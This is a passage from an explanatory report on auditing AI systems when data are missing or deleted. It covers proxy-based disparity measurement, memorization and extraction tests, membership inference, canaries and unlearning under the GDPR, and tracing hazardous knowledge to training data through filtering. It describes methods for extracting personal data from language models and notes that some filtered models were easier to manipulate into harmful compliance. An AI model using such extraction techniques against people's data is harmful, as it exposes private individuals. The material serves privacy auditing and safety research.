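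Mortgage lending offers a better check on proxies because American law requires lenders to record applicants' race. The studies that Xin and colleagues review disagree on the direction of the error. Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018) found that BISG tended to overstate racial disparities in mortgages. Voicu (2018) found that it could understate them, depending on how the analyst used the probabilities. Greenwald and colleagues (2024) also found understatement in a study of loan approvals that used images of people to judge the accuracy of proxy race. Part of the explanation, according to Chen and colleagues (2019), is that a proxy tends to exaggerate a gap when differences between neighbourhoods dominate, and that estimates can shift considerably with the probability an analyst requires before assigning a label.

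For most credit other than mortgages, American law generally bars lenders from collecting data on race, so regulators have used proxies despite their problems. In 2013 they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing of car loans, in a case that relied on inferred race. Republican staff in Congress later called the method "junk science", which goes too far, since a proxy can still show where to look for discrimination. But Xin and colleagues are right to recommend treating a proxy result as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure.

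### Putting bounds on a disparity

An evaluator who does not trust a single estimate can report a range. The most cautious range includes every disparity consistent with the data, whatever the pattern of labelling errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considered this approach for audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but the range was too wide to show whether Black taxpayers were audited more or less often than others.

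They narrowed it by making assumptions they could check. The IRS does not record race, so they used BIFSG on about 148 million tax returns from 2014 to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The weighted estimate counts each person partly in each group, so a taxpayer with a 70 per cent chance of being Black adds 0.7 to the Black group's count and 0.3 to the non-Black group's. The line estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 100 per cent.

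Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited someone, B whether that person is Black and b the estimated probability. In a large sample with accurate probabilities:

Weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

Line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

E is the average, Var the variance and Cov the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The covariance in the weighted estimate is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits. The covariance in the line estimate is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. This could happen if people with distinctively Black names or addresses also tend to be poorer and the IRS audits poorer people more. When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the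 line estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates are too high or both are too low, and the range between them may not include the true gap. In the rental example, suppose everyone labelled A is assigned an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group A, and everyone labelled B a 10 per cent chance. When labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes, the two estimates are about 5 and 10 points, so the range just reaches the true gap of 10. When the errors depend on neighbourhood, the estimates are 10.6 and 21.4 points, and the true gap falls outside the range.

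To check the signs of the two covariances, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter rolls, which record self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, and data from six other states gave similar results. The weighted estimate put audit rates at 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

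Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so a range was enough here. The bounds are less reliable for parts of the population. Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the researchers could not confirm the sign of one covariance. In the North Carolina data for that group, the true gap was slightly larger than the upper bound.

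The method reduces the need for group labels but doesn't remove it, because checking its assumptions requires knowing the race of enough people. The rental platform has no voter roll to match against, and many countries have no voter roll that records ethnicity. The platform could survey a sample of applicants instead, but it would need to keep their answers linked to their names, addresses and outcomes until the check was finished.

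### Why paired prompts miss real disparities

The IRS used an algorithm that did not consider race to select most audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, so a paired test that changed only the taxpayer's race would have found no difference. Black claimants were audited more often largely because the IRS prioritised people who overclaimed credits over people who under-reported income. In simulations, Elzayn and colleagues found that an algorithm aimed at the total tax owed would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants.

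Like the rental platform's test with invented applicants, this kind of test can detect whether a model reacts to a signal of identity, but it misses any disparity caused by other differences between the groups.

The same limit applies to chatbots, where paired tests are popular because companies rarely know their users' race. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large study at OpenAI. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the users had different names. A language model compared the responses across 66 common tasks, so the researchers had to read fewer private conversations. The study required stored prompts but no record of anyone's race or gender.

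The study found no significant difference in the quality of responses. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of response pairs overall, though the rate exceeded 2 per cent for the oldest model when users asked for a story. The results for race are less certain because the language model's judgments agreed less closely with those of human raters.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect bias linked to what people write about or how they write. They also could not replay whole conversations, since a different first answer might have led the user to say something else. They could not determine how differences in responses affected people's lives.

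### Which signal of identity to use

Later researchers looked for signals other than names. Kearney and colleagues (2025) compiled questions about health, salaries, legal rights and other matters, and preceded them with earlier conversations by people from known groups. This exposed the model to cues in people's writing that a name test leaves out. Two large studies in 2026 reused these questions to test whether the choice of signal affects the result.

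*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared four kinds of demographic signal: names, dialect, conversation history and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". The study ran 14.8 million prompts on three models, including GPT-5.2, using questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. It measured how far the signal in each prompt moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any signal, and whether different signals moved the answers in similar ways.

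Different lists of names for the same group had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. Dialect differed most from the other signals of the same race, with an average correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.98 when the researchers kept the signal and switched the race, but 0.66 when they kept the race and switched the signal, so the form of the signal affected the answers more than the race it was supposed to indicate. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the model look more favourable to Black users and others made it look less favourable.

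Part of this is unsurprising, because translating a question into African American English changes its wording as well as the user's apparent identity. A model may handle the dialect badly without associating it with race. Either way, the worse answer is a problem for a user who writes in the dialect, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) tested six signals of users' demographic groups on seven models and collected 10.5 million responses. Average responses were strongly correlated across signals, but the differences between groups varied with the signal used. In one example, a model answered yes to a health question when the prompt gave no information about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When the prompt gave a name instead, it answered yes only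 to men. An evaluator who used only names would have found a gender gap in this example that did not appear when users stated their gender.

Explicit statements generally produced more bias than subtler signals. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of test. For most models, net bias (the share of answers that shifted towards a person minus the share that shifted away) fell when cultural names replaced explicit labels. Users seldom state their race when asking a medical question, so tests with explicit labels may poorly reflect ordinary use. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversation histories the most realistic signal, and no other signal reliably reproduced the effects of those histories.

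An evaluator should therefore test several signals, including those the deployed model would receive, and report each result separately. An average could hide that two signals show opposite disparities.

Even perfectly chosen signals would leave out what users themselves bring to a conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, compared responses to real users with different demographics and psychological risks. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions when users at high psychological risk expressed distress about something in their lives. On the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, the content of the conversation affected the chatbot's behaviour more than the user's characteristics did. These comparisons required information about the users as well as their conversations.

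### Does measuring disparities endanger minorities?

Some people object to collecting group data even for a good purpose. Papageorgiou points out that population records have helped persecutors find members of racial and religious groups. A company's promise to use ethnicity data only for fairness tests offers little protection if someone steals the data or a government demands it.

Inferring demographic data avoids asking people for it but raises other objections. People lose their say over how the company describes them, and critics have compared the practice to physiognomy, the discredited art of reading character from faces. Inference requires surnames, addresses or other details as well as the outcomes, and it is still subject to privacy law. Papageorgiou argues that an inferred ethnicity is special category data under the GDPR even when the guess is wrong, and that ordinary data used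 to make the guess can also become special category data.

She suggests that ethnicity data collected directly is more open to misuse than surnames and addresses, because a thief who steals those still has to work out who belongs to which group. This holds only if the company does not keep its guesses. Stored proxy labels are as easy to search as survey answers, and their errors would expose some people to discrimination aimed at a group they do not belong to. A company that uses proxies should delete the labels once it has calculated the totals it needs, or at least store them apart from the names.

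The main reply to the objection is that leaving group membership unrecorded does not prevent discrimination. The IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others even though it did not know taxpayers' race. Outsiders could show this disparity only by inferring race, but it harmed Black taxpayers whether or not anyone measured it. EU law also gives this argument some weight, since an exception now in Article 4a of the AI Act permits some use of special category data to detect bias.

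That reply justifies a measurement only if someone will act on the result. Andrus and colleagues deliberately do not recommend simply lowering the barriers to companies collecting demographic data, and they note doubts about whether fairness techniques address discrimination at all. If the rental platform has no plan for changing its model, asking applicants for their ethnicity exposes them to risk with no benefit to them. If it has a plan, it can reduce the risk by asking a voluntary sample instead of everyone, and by using paired prompts when the only question is whether a name changes the model's output.

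## Testing whether a model has memorized personal data

An evaluator who lacks group labels can still survey people or infer their membership, but there is no similar substitute for training text that a developer has deleted. Suppose the rental platform trains an existing language model further on old emails with applicants so that the model can draft replies, and one draft contains a stranger's name and phone number. The model may have memorized them from an old email, or it may have made them up, as language models often do. The platform can settle this by searching the emails, but only if it still has them.

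It is just as hard to check that a model does not reproduce someone's personal data. If a former applicant sends an erasure request, the platform can delete her emails in minutes, but no one can show that the model no longer reproduces her details without knowing what they were.

Language models can leak personal data from their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how they got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and addresses. Sixteen of the passages they extracted contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the internet, so the model became the main place to find it.

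### Extraction tests

An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce a given piece of its training text. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. Give the model the prefix.
3. Compare what it writes next with the true suffix.

An evaluator can skip the first step by letting the model write freely and looking for anything that resembles personal data, but the third step still requires the training text. For example, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) used a program to find email addresses in models' output, but counted an address as extracted only if it appeared in the training data.

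A single attempt shows only whether the model produced the suffix that time. Evaluators who can see the probability the model gives each token in the suffix can multiply these to get the probability of the whole suffix. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90 per cent probability, its chance of producing them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A suffix can therefore have a low overall probability even when the model gives every token in it a high probability.

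Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of passages in a random sample of text from the same book collection. Yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, while less than 0.4 per cent of the novel *Sandman Slim* could be extracted with a probability of at least 1 per cent. A low average is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of any one book, or presumably of any one person's emails.

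The evaluator also needs text from outside the training data, because a model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. The model reproduced 10-token suffixes for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false positives. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

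Personal details are often short, so a model can sometimes guess them correctly. It is unlikely to guess a phone number, but it could easily complete "She works as a" with "nurse" without having seen an email containing that sentence.

To decide whether one passage's score is high enough to show memorization, Cooper and colleagues compare it with the scores of N control passages that the model never saw:

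p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

A small p means that the passage scores higher than almost any unseen text. The lowest possible p is 1 per cent with 99 controls and 0.1 per cent with 999. The controls must also resemble the training text. For the rental platform, the best controls would be applicants' emails that it left out of training, but those are also personal data and have their own retention window.

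This test can miss passages that are still in the model, since a different prompt might bring them out. It can also flag passages that are almost impossible to extract in practice. In a separate test on books, the researchers set the threshold for memorization at the highest score of any original passage in a newer book by the same author. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage.

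### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, even if the model won't repeat it. A record's presence in the data can itself be sensitive. If a debt advice charity trained a model on its clients' letters, showing that someone's letter was among them would reveal that the person had sought help with debt.

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, or how badly the model predicts the record's words. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training data. To check the test's reliability, an evaluator needs records known to be in the training data (members) and comparable records known not to be (non-members). Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the test rates a random member as more likely to be training data than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect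 test gives 1.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built a set of models for measuring this. They trained models in pairs on the same text, except that one of each pair also saw inserted passages, including invented biographies. They chose at random how many times to insert each passage, so members and non-members did not differ in any systematic way. The loss test gave these AUCs on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

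| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-known books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An email to a landlord probably appears in the training data only once or twice, and the test does little better than guessing on text that rare. A name and phone number in the signature of every message are far more exposed because they repeat.

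Stronger tests exist, but they need much more data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models on random subsets of a large text collection. They compared models trained with and without a given record to estimate how much training on that record lowers its loss. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, though it reached about 0.8 when one model was trained for ten passes over the same data. These models had at most a billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to today's largest ones. A company that has deleted its training set cannot run this test, because the reference models must be trained on the same pool of records.

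Membership inference also can't replace extraction tests. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues flagged most strongly as training data, 713 were, but the researchers could not extract any of these with meaningful probability. Extracting the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

Poorly matched groups can make a model appear to leak training data when it doesn't. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) gives the example of an audit in which the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. A classifier could separate the two groups by topic and vocabulary without consulting the model. The paper's method corrects for this by estimating how likely each record is to be a member from its content alone, then discounting the test's guesses accordingly. It works on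 a finished model and needs only some of the training data, but it loses power if the two groups barely overlap.

The rental platform can avoid the problem by holding back a random set of emails from training. It would have to choose them before training starts, since it cannot create a truly random split afterwards.

### Checking that a model has forgotten a record

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove what it learned from certain records, without training it again from scratch. The ideal way to check that this worked is to train a second model in the same way but without those records, then test whether both models give similar outputs on them. But few companies would train a large model a second time to answer one person's erasure request.

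The Hubble model pairs let researchers make this comparison. Wei and colleagues took passages that had appeared 256 times in their largest model's training data and tried to make the model forget half of them while remembering the other half. None of the three unlearning methods they tested succeeded. On the target passages, each method moved the model's behaviour closer to that of the paired model trained without them, but it also damaged the model's memory of the passages it was supposed to keep. An evaluator who looked only at the target records would have missed that damage, so even a check on one person's data requires other people's records.

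An evaluator needs to know each fact about the person and ask for it in several ways, because testing one exact sentence can miss what a model has memorized. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply personal details in answer to new questions, and they memorized some kinds of detail, such as email addresses and occupations, differently from others.

Without a second model, the platform could compare the person's emails with emails the model has not seen, as in the extraction test. If her emails scored well above these controls before unlearning but not afterwards, that is some evidence that the method worked, though not proof that nothing remains. Either way, if the platform deletes her emails before unlearning, it can neither apply the methods in the Hubble study, which need the target text as input, nor check the result.

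### Canaries and exposure

An evaluator can avoid using real records by adding canaries, which are artificial records with a made-up secret, to the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Carlini and colleagues, introduced a way to test models with canaries and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting text as people write emails.

The rental platform could add an invented email to its training data that reads "The key safe code is 482913", with the six digits drawn at random. After training, it would calculate how probable the model finds each of the million possible codes in that sentence and rank them. The exposure of the canary, in bits, is:

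exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

The base-2 logarithm of one million is about 19.9. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 18.9 = 1 bit. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it at random, so the chance of reaching k bits by luck is about 1 in 2ᵏ, which is one half for 1 bit and roughly one in a thousand for 10 bits.

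Exposure can reveal memorization long before the model starts repeating the code. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper on models that generate patient records, points out that recovering a random code is clear evidence of memorization because nobody can infer it from general knowledge. Since canaries don't describe real people, the platform can keep them indefinitely, publish them and rerun the test when someone invents a better attack.

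Canaries can be readable text as well as simple codes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write unusual but readable emails, then planted 3,000 in the training data and kept another 3,000 out as controls. Testers using this method need to know the format of the private data but don't need to read the data itself. Strange canaries are easier to detect, so they help estimate the worst case, while realistic ones are better evidence about ordinary users' data. The researchers recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the final model, so the company has to prepare them in advance.

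### What canaries miss

A canary test measures how readily a training process memorizes a certain kind of record. It cannot show whether the model has memorized a particular applicant's phone number, and its results may not apply even to similar records.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers trained models to rewrite emails, using examples that contained secret codes. When a code appeared in both the draft and the rewritten email, the models learned to copy it and often could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the draft, even after many repetitions in training. When the code appeared only in the rewritten email, the models had to memorize it and could come to recall it reliably. For the rental platform, this suggests that a phone number in an applicant's message may carry a different risk from one that appears only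 in the platform's reply, so a canary placed in one position would be a poor test of the risk in the other.

The results also depended on when a canary appeared in training and which other canaries were in the data. Canaries that appeared late could show stronger signs of memorization than canaries that appeared more often but earlier. In one small model, canaries that appeared twice showed clear signs of memorization when the data also included canaries with up to 64 copies, but showed none when every canary appeared only twice.

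Wei and colleagues also found that later text leaves a stronger trace, but saw little interference between the passages they inserted. They compared averages across very different kinds of text, such as biographies and exam questions, while the OpenAI study used many near-identical secrets. Interference may therefore be worst among records that share a format, as a company's emails often do.

Tests with unusual canaries can also miss leaks in everyday use. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that a model may memorize a strange canary but almost never produce it in response to normal prompts. Real records that resemble the model's usual output could leak more easily, so a low result from a single test design is weak evidence that they are safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and varying when the canaries appear.

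### The legal bind

In the EU, memorization affects whether the law treats the model itself as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this at the Irish regulator's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

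The GDPR does not apply to running a truly anonymous model, even if the company trained it unlawfully. To support a claim that its model is anonymous, the company should be able to show regulators who tested it, how and with what results. The European Data Protection Board lists membership inference and the repetition of training data among the attacks to test. If a regulator cannot confirm that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

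Storage limitation, however, makes this testing harder, because the best evidence comes from checking the model against its training records, which the company must delete once they have served their purpose. The company can state testing as one of its purposes, but testing has no obvious end date. The board wants regulators to consider technological developments, and it warns that passing a test "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks" that the test covered. A company could use this to justify keeping its training data indefinitely. The rental platform would then store every applicant's emails to show that its model does not reveal them, and the stored emails would probably endanger applicants more than the model does.

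The board's list of evidence is not mandatory, which makes this problem less severe. A company can also point to how it filtered personal data out before training, or to its use of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Canary results would help too. But the outcome is hard to predict. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* says the bar is high for developers of every size and warns that national regulators may apply it differently.

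### Keeping hashes

A company could delete its training text but keep hashes of it, which are short codes that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the text from its hash. If the platform had kept hashes of applicants' phone numbers, it could hash the number in the suspicious draft and look for a match.

That would settle the opening example, but hashes allow few other tests. The platform could not use them to prompt the model with the start of an old email, calculate the probability of a suffix or measure the model's loss on a record. Exact matching also misses near-copies, because changing even a comma gives a completely different hash. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-copy can be just as good evidence of memorization as an exact one.

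Hashes of short details, such as phone numbers, are not very private. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the company that holds the key. These hashes are best treated as pseudonymised data, to which storage limitation still applies.

### Keeping a small sealed sample

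The platform could instead delete most of its emails but securely keep a few thousand for testing, along with a similar number that it held back from training. This would allow both extraction tests and membership inference. Cebere and colleagues' method, for example, can use any subset of the training data as its members.

A sample can miss rare cases. Suppose the platform tests 3,000 random emails and extracts none. If the model would reveal one email in 1,000, the chance of this result would be about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The platform can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If it trained the model on two million emails, up to 2,000 could still be extractable, and the EDPB's standard covers every person in the data.

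The sample would be more useful if it contained the emails most at risk of leaking. The Hubble results suggest that text is more at risk if it has many copies or appears late in training, and Hayes and colleagues found that longer records were often more vulnerable to membership inference. If the model did not reveal these emails, the rest would probably be safer, but the platform could no longer calculate a leak rate for the whole set. The sample would still be personal data, so it would need its own deletion date, and people could ask to have their emails removed.

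### Testing before deletion

The most defensible option is to run every test before the retention window closes, keep the scores and then delete the records. The platform could test all two million emails instead of a sample, which would show whether a few people's emails are far more exposed than average.

These results will become outdated, however, as extraction methods improve. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues estimated that a passage with a 0.1 per cent probability of being generated would take about 1,000 attempts to extract. They later found that a different method can often produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage in a single attempt. A company that had tested its model, judged the risk acceptable and deleted the text could not repeat the test with the new method. It could still run the new method on its canaries, which would show whether the method is more powerful in general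 but not whose emails it exposes.

When a person asks for her data to be erased, the platform can test the model with her emails, apply an unlearning method if the model leaks them, test again and only then delete them. Maryland allows 45 days to respond, which may be enough time for this but is hardly enough to retrain a large model. If a better attack appears years later and she still has her own copies of the emails, the platform could, with her consent, use them for one more test and delete them the same day.

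## Tracing dangerous knowledge to training data

A model can learn dangerous information from training text without ever repeating the text word for word. Suppose a government evaluator finds that a language model answers questions about biological threats far better than expected. The evaluator wants to know whether the knowledge came from particular documents, and whether the model would still have it if the developer had left them out. An extraction test cannot answer these questions, because it shows only whether the model reproduces passages from its training data. The evaluator needs provenance, the record of which training documents a model's knowledge or behaviour came from.

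If a thousand web pages explain the same fact, many of them may have helped teach it to the model, but removing any one page would change almost nothing. A model may also combine facts from several harmless documents into a harmful answer, in which case there is no dangerous document to find.

Evaluators have three main methods, and all of them need the corpus, meaning the full body of training text.

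| Method | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the corpus | Which documents share wording with the model's answer | The corpus and a search index |
| Estimating influence | Which documents probably made the answer more likely | The corpus and the model's parameters |
| Training comparison models | Whether a model lacks the knowledge when a set of documents is left out | The corpus, a way to pick out the set, and the computing power to train again |

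### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo models and lets anyone search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the search tool, which covers all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct. Given an answer from the model, it works as follows:

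1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

The search takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because Ai2 sorted the corpus in advance, as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can find a phrase without scanning the whole corpus.

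A match suggests where a model may have learned something but doesn't prove it. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same wording in several documents. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from a page that phrased it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer.

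Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. A model that explains a hazardous technique in its own words would cause the same problem, so an evaluator who finds no match cannot conclude that the corpus contained no source.

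### Estimating a document's influence

An evaluator who wants a cause needs to know what would have happened without the document. The ideal measure compares two models, one trained on the whole corpus D and one trained on everything except document d:

influence of d = loss on the answer without d − loss on the answer with d

Suppose the full model gives the answer a probability of 60 per cent, and the model trained without document d gives it 50 per cent. The losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, so the document's influence is 0.18. A positive figure means the document made the answer more likely.

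Nobody can calculate this effect for every document in a large corpus. For OLMo 2, it would take 3.2 billion extra training runs. Even for one document, a small chance difference between two runs may be larger than the document's effect.

Researchers therefore estimate influence from the finished model. An influence function calculates how the model's parameters would have shifted if a document had counted slightly less in training, then how that shift would have changed the loss. This avoids retraining but requires a calculation on the text of each candidate document, so it cannot be done for documents the developer has deleted. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so they matched text instead.

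It is also hard to check whether an estimate is right. *TRAK* (2023) used a benchmark in which a language model is trained further on a set of abstracts. The benchmark selects the facts the model gets right only after this training, and a method scores well if it finds the abstracts that state each fact. Researchers using the benchmark have a list of those abstracts, but an evaluator investigating an ordinary model doesn't. The list also doesn't show whether the model learned more from some of the abstracts than from others.

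Even a perfect measurement of each document's influence could mislead an evaluator who is deciding what to remove. If 20 documents state the same hazardous fact, each might have an influence close to zero because the model would still learn the fact from the other 19. The evaluator would have to leave out all 20 together.

### Training models on filtered data

Filtering experiments trace dangerous knowledge to whole categories of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with questions about related biology that is not itself dangerous.

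The filter used a list of about 6,000 technical terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. The stricter version discarded every document containing two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent from the final phase, which used more specialised text. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and only 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents were removed.

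The researchers first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

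The filtered models were also slow to learn what filtering had removed. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not a large amount in absolute terms and that a stronger attack might succeed.

This is good evidence that the knowledge came from the removed documents. But the strict filter removed more than 30 million of the corpus's over 400 million documents, because the researchers preferred removing too many to removing too few. The experiment therefore traces the knowledge to a category of text, and narrowing down the source would require training more models with smaller sets of documents left out.

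Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while tests of ordinary knowledge showed no significant drop. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only the accuracy above chance:

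1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge for filtering to remove. Anthropic called the model "medium" in size and did not publish its parameter count or the share of data removed, which makes the result hard to compare with the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can look accurate and still pick the wrong documents. They had no labelled examples of harmful text, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The classifier that did best on these needed too much computing power to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to recheck text flagged by a less demanding classifier. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The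 researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a classifier's label to show that a document taught the model something dangerous.

### Newer filtering experiments

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a hazardous subject. Filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered one. If the trend continues, filtering could be highly effective on today's leading models, but they are far larger than any in the study.

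*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained models of several sizes with different levels of filtering, then measured how much computing power it took to restore the lost capability. This is more useful than only checking whether the capability is gone, because someone with enough data and computing power may be able to restore it.

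### What filtering leaves in place

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their models trained on filtered data answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so its answers might come from a website that was never in the training corpus. Before tracing an answer to training data, the evaluator should run the model without search and check what else was in its prompt.

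Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests can emerge without any particular text. If they are right, evaluators have a much better chance of tracing dangerous knowledge to its training data than of tracing harmful behaviour.

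If a developer must delete its corpus, comparison models it has already trained still let other researchers study the effect of the missing documents without seeing any text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for this purpose but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. However, the developer has to choose what to leave out before it deletes the corpus, and a model that has memorized personal data may itself fall under the GDPR.

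### How much is privacy law to blame?

Privacy law is a minor obstacle to this kind of investigation because hazardous technical text mostly describes materials and methods, and such descriptions are not personal data. Difficulties arise because web corpora mix this text with personal data. A scientific paper includes its authors' names and email addresses, and a forum post may explain a technique under the writer's real name.

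A developer can usually remove the personal details and keep the technical text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sensitive personal details from all its pretraining text and also filtered harmful content. If a developer removes personal details before training and keeps the cleaned corpus, the evaluator loses nothing, because the model never saw those details. Removing them after training would break a few text matches but leave most of each document searchable.

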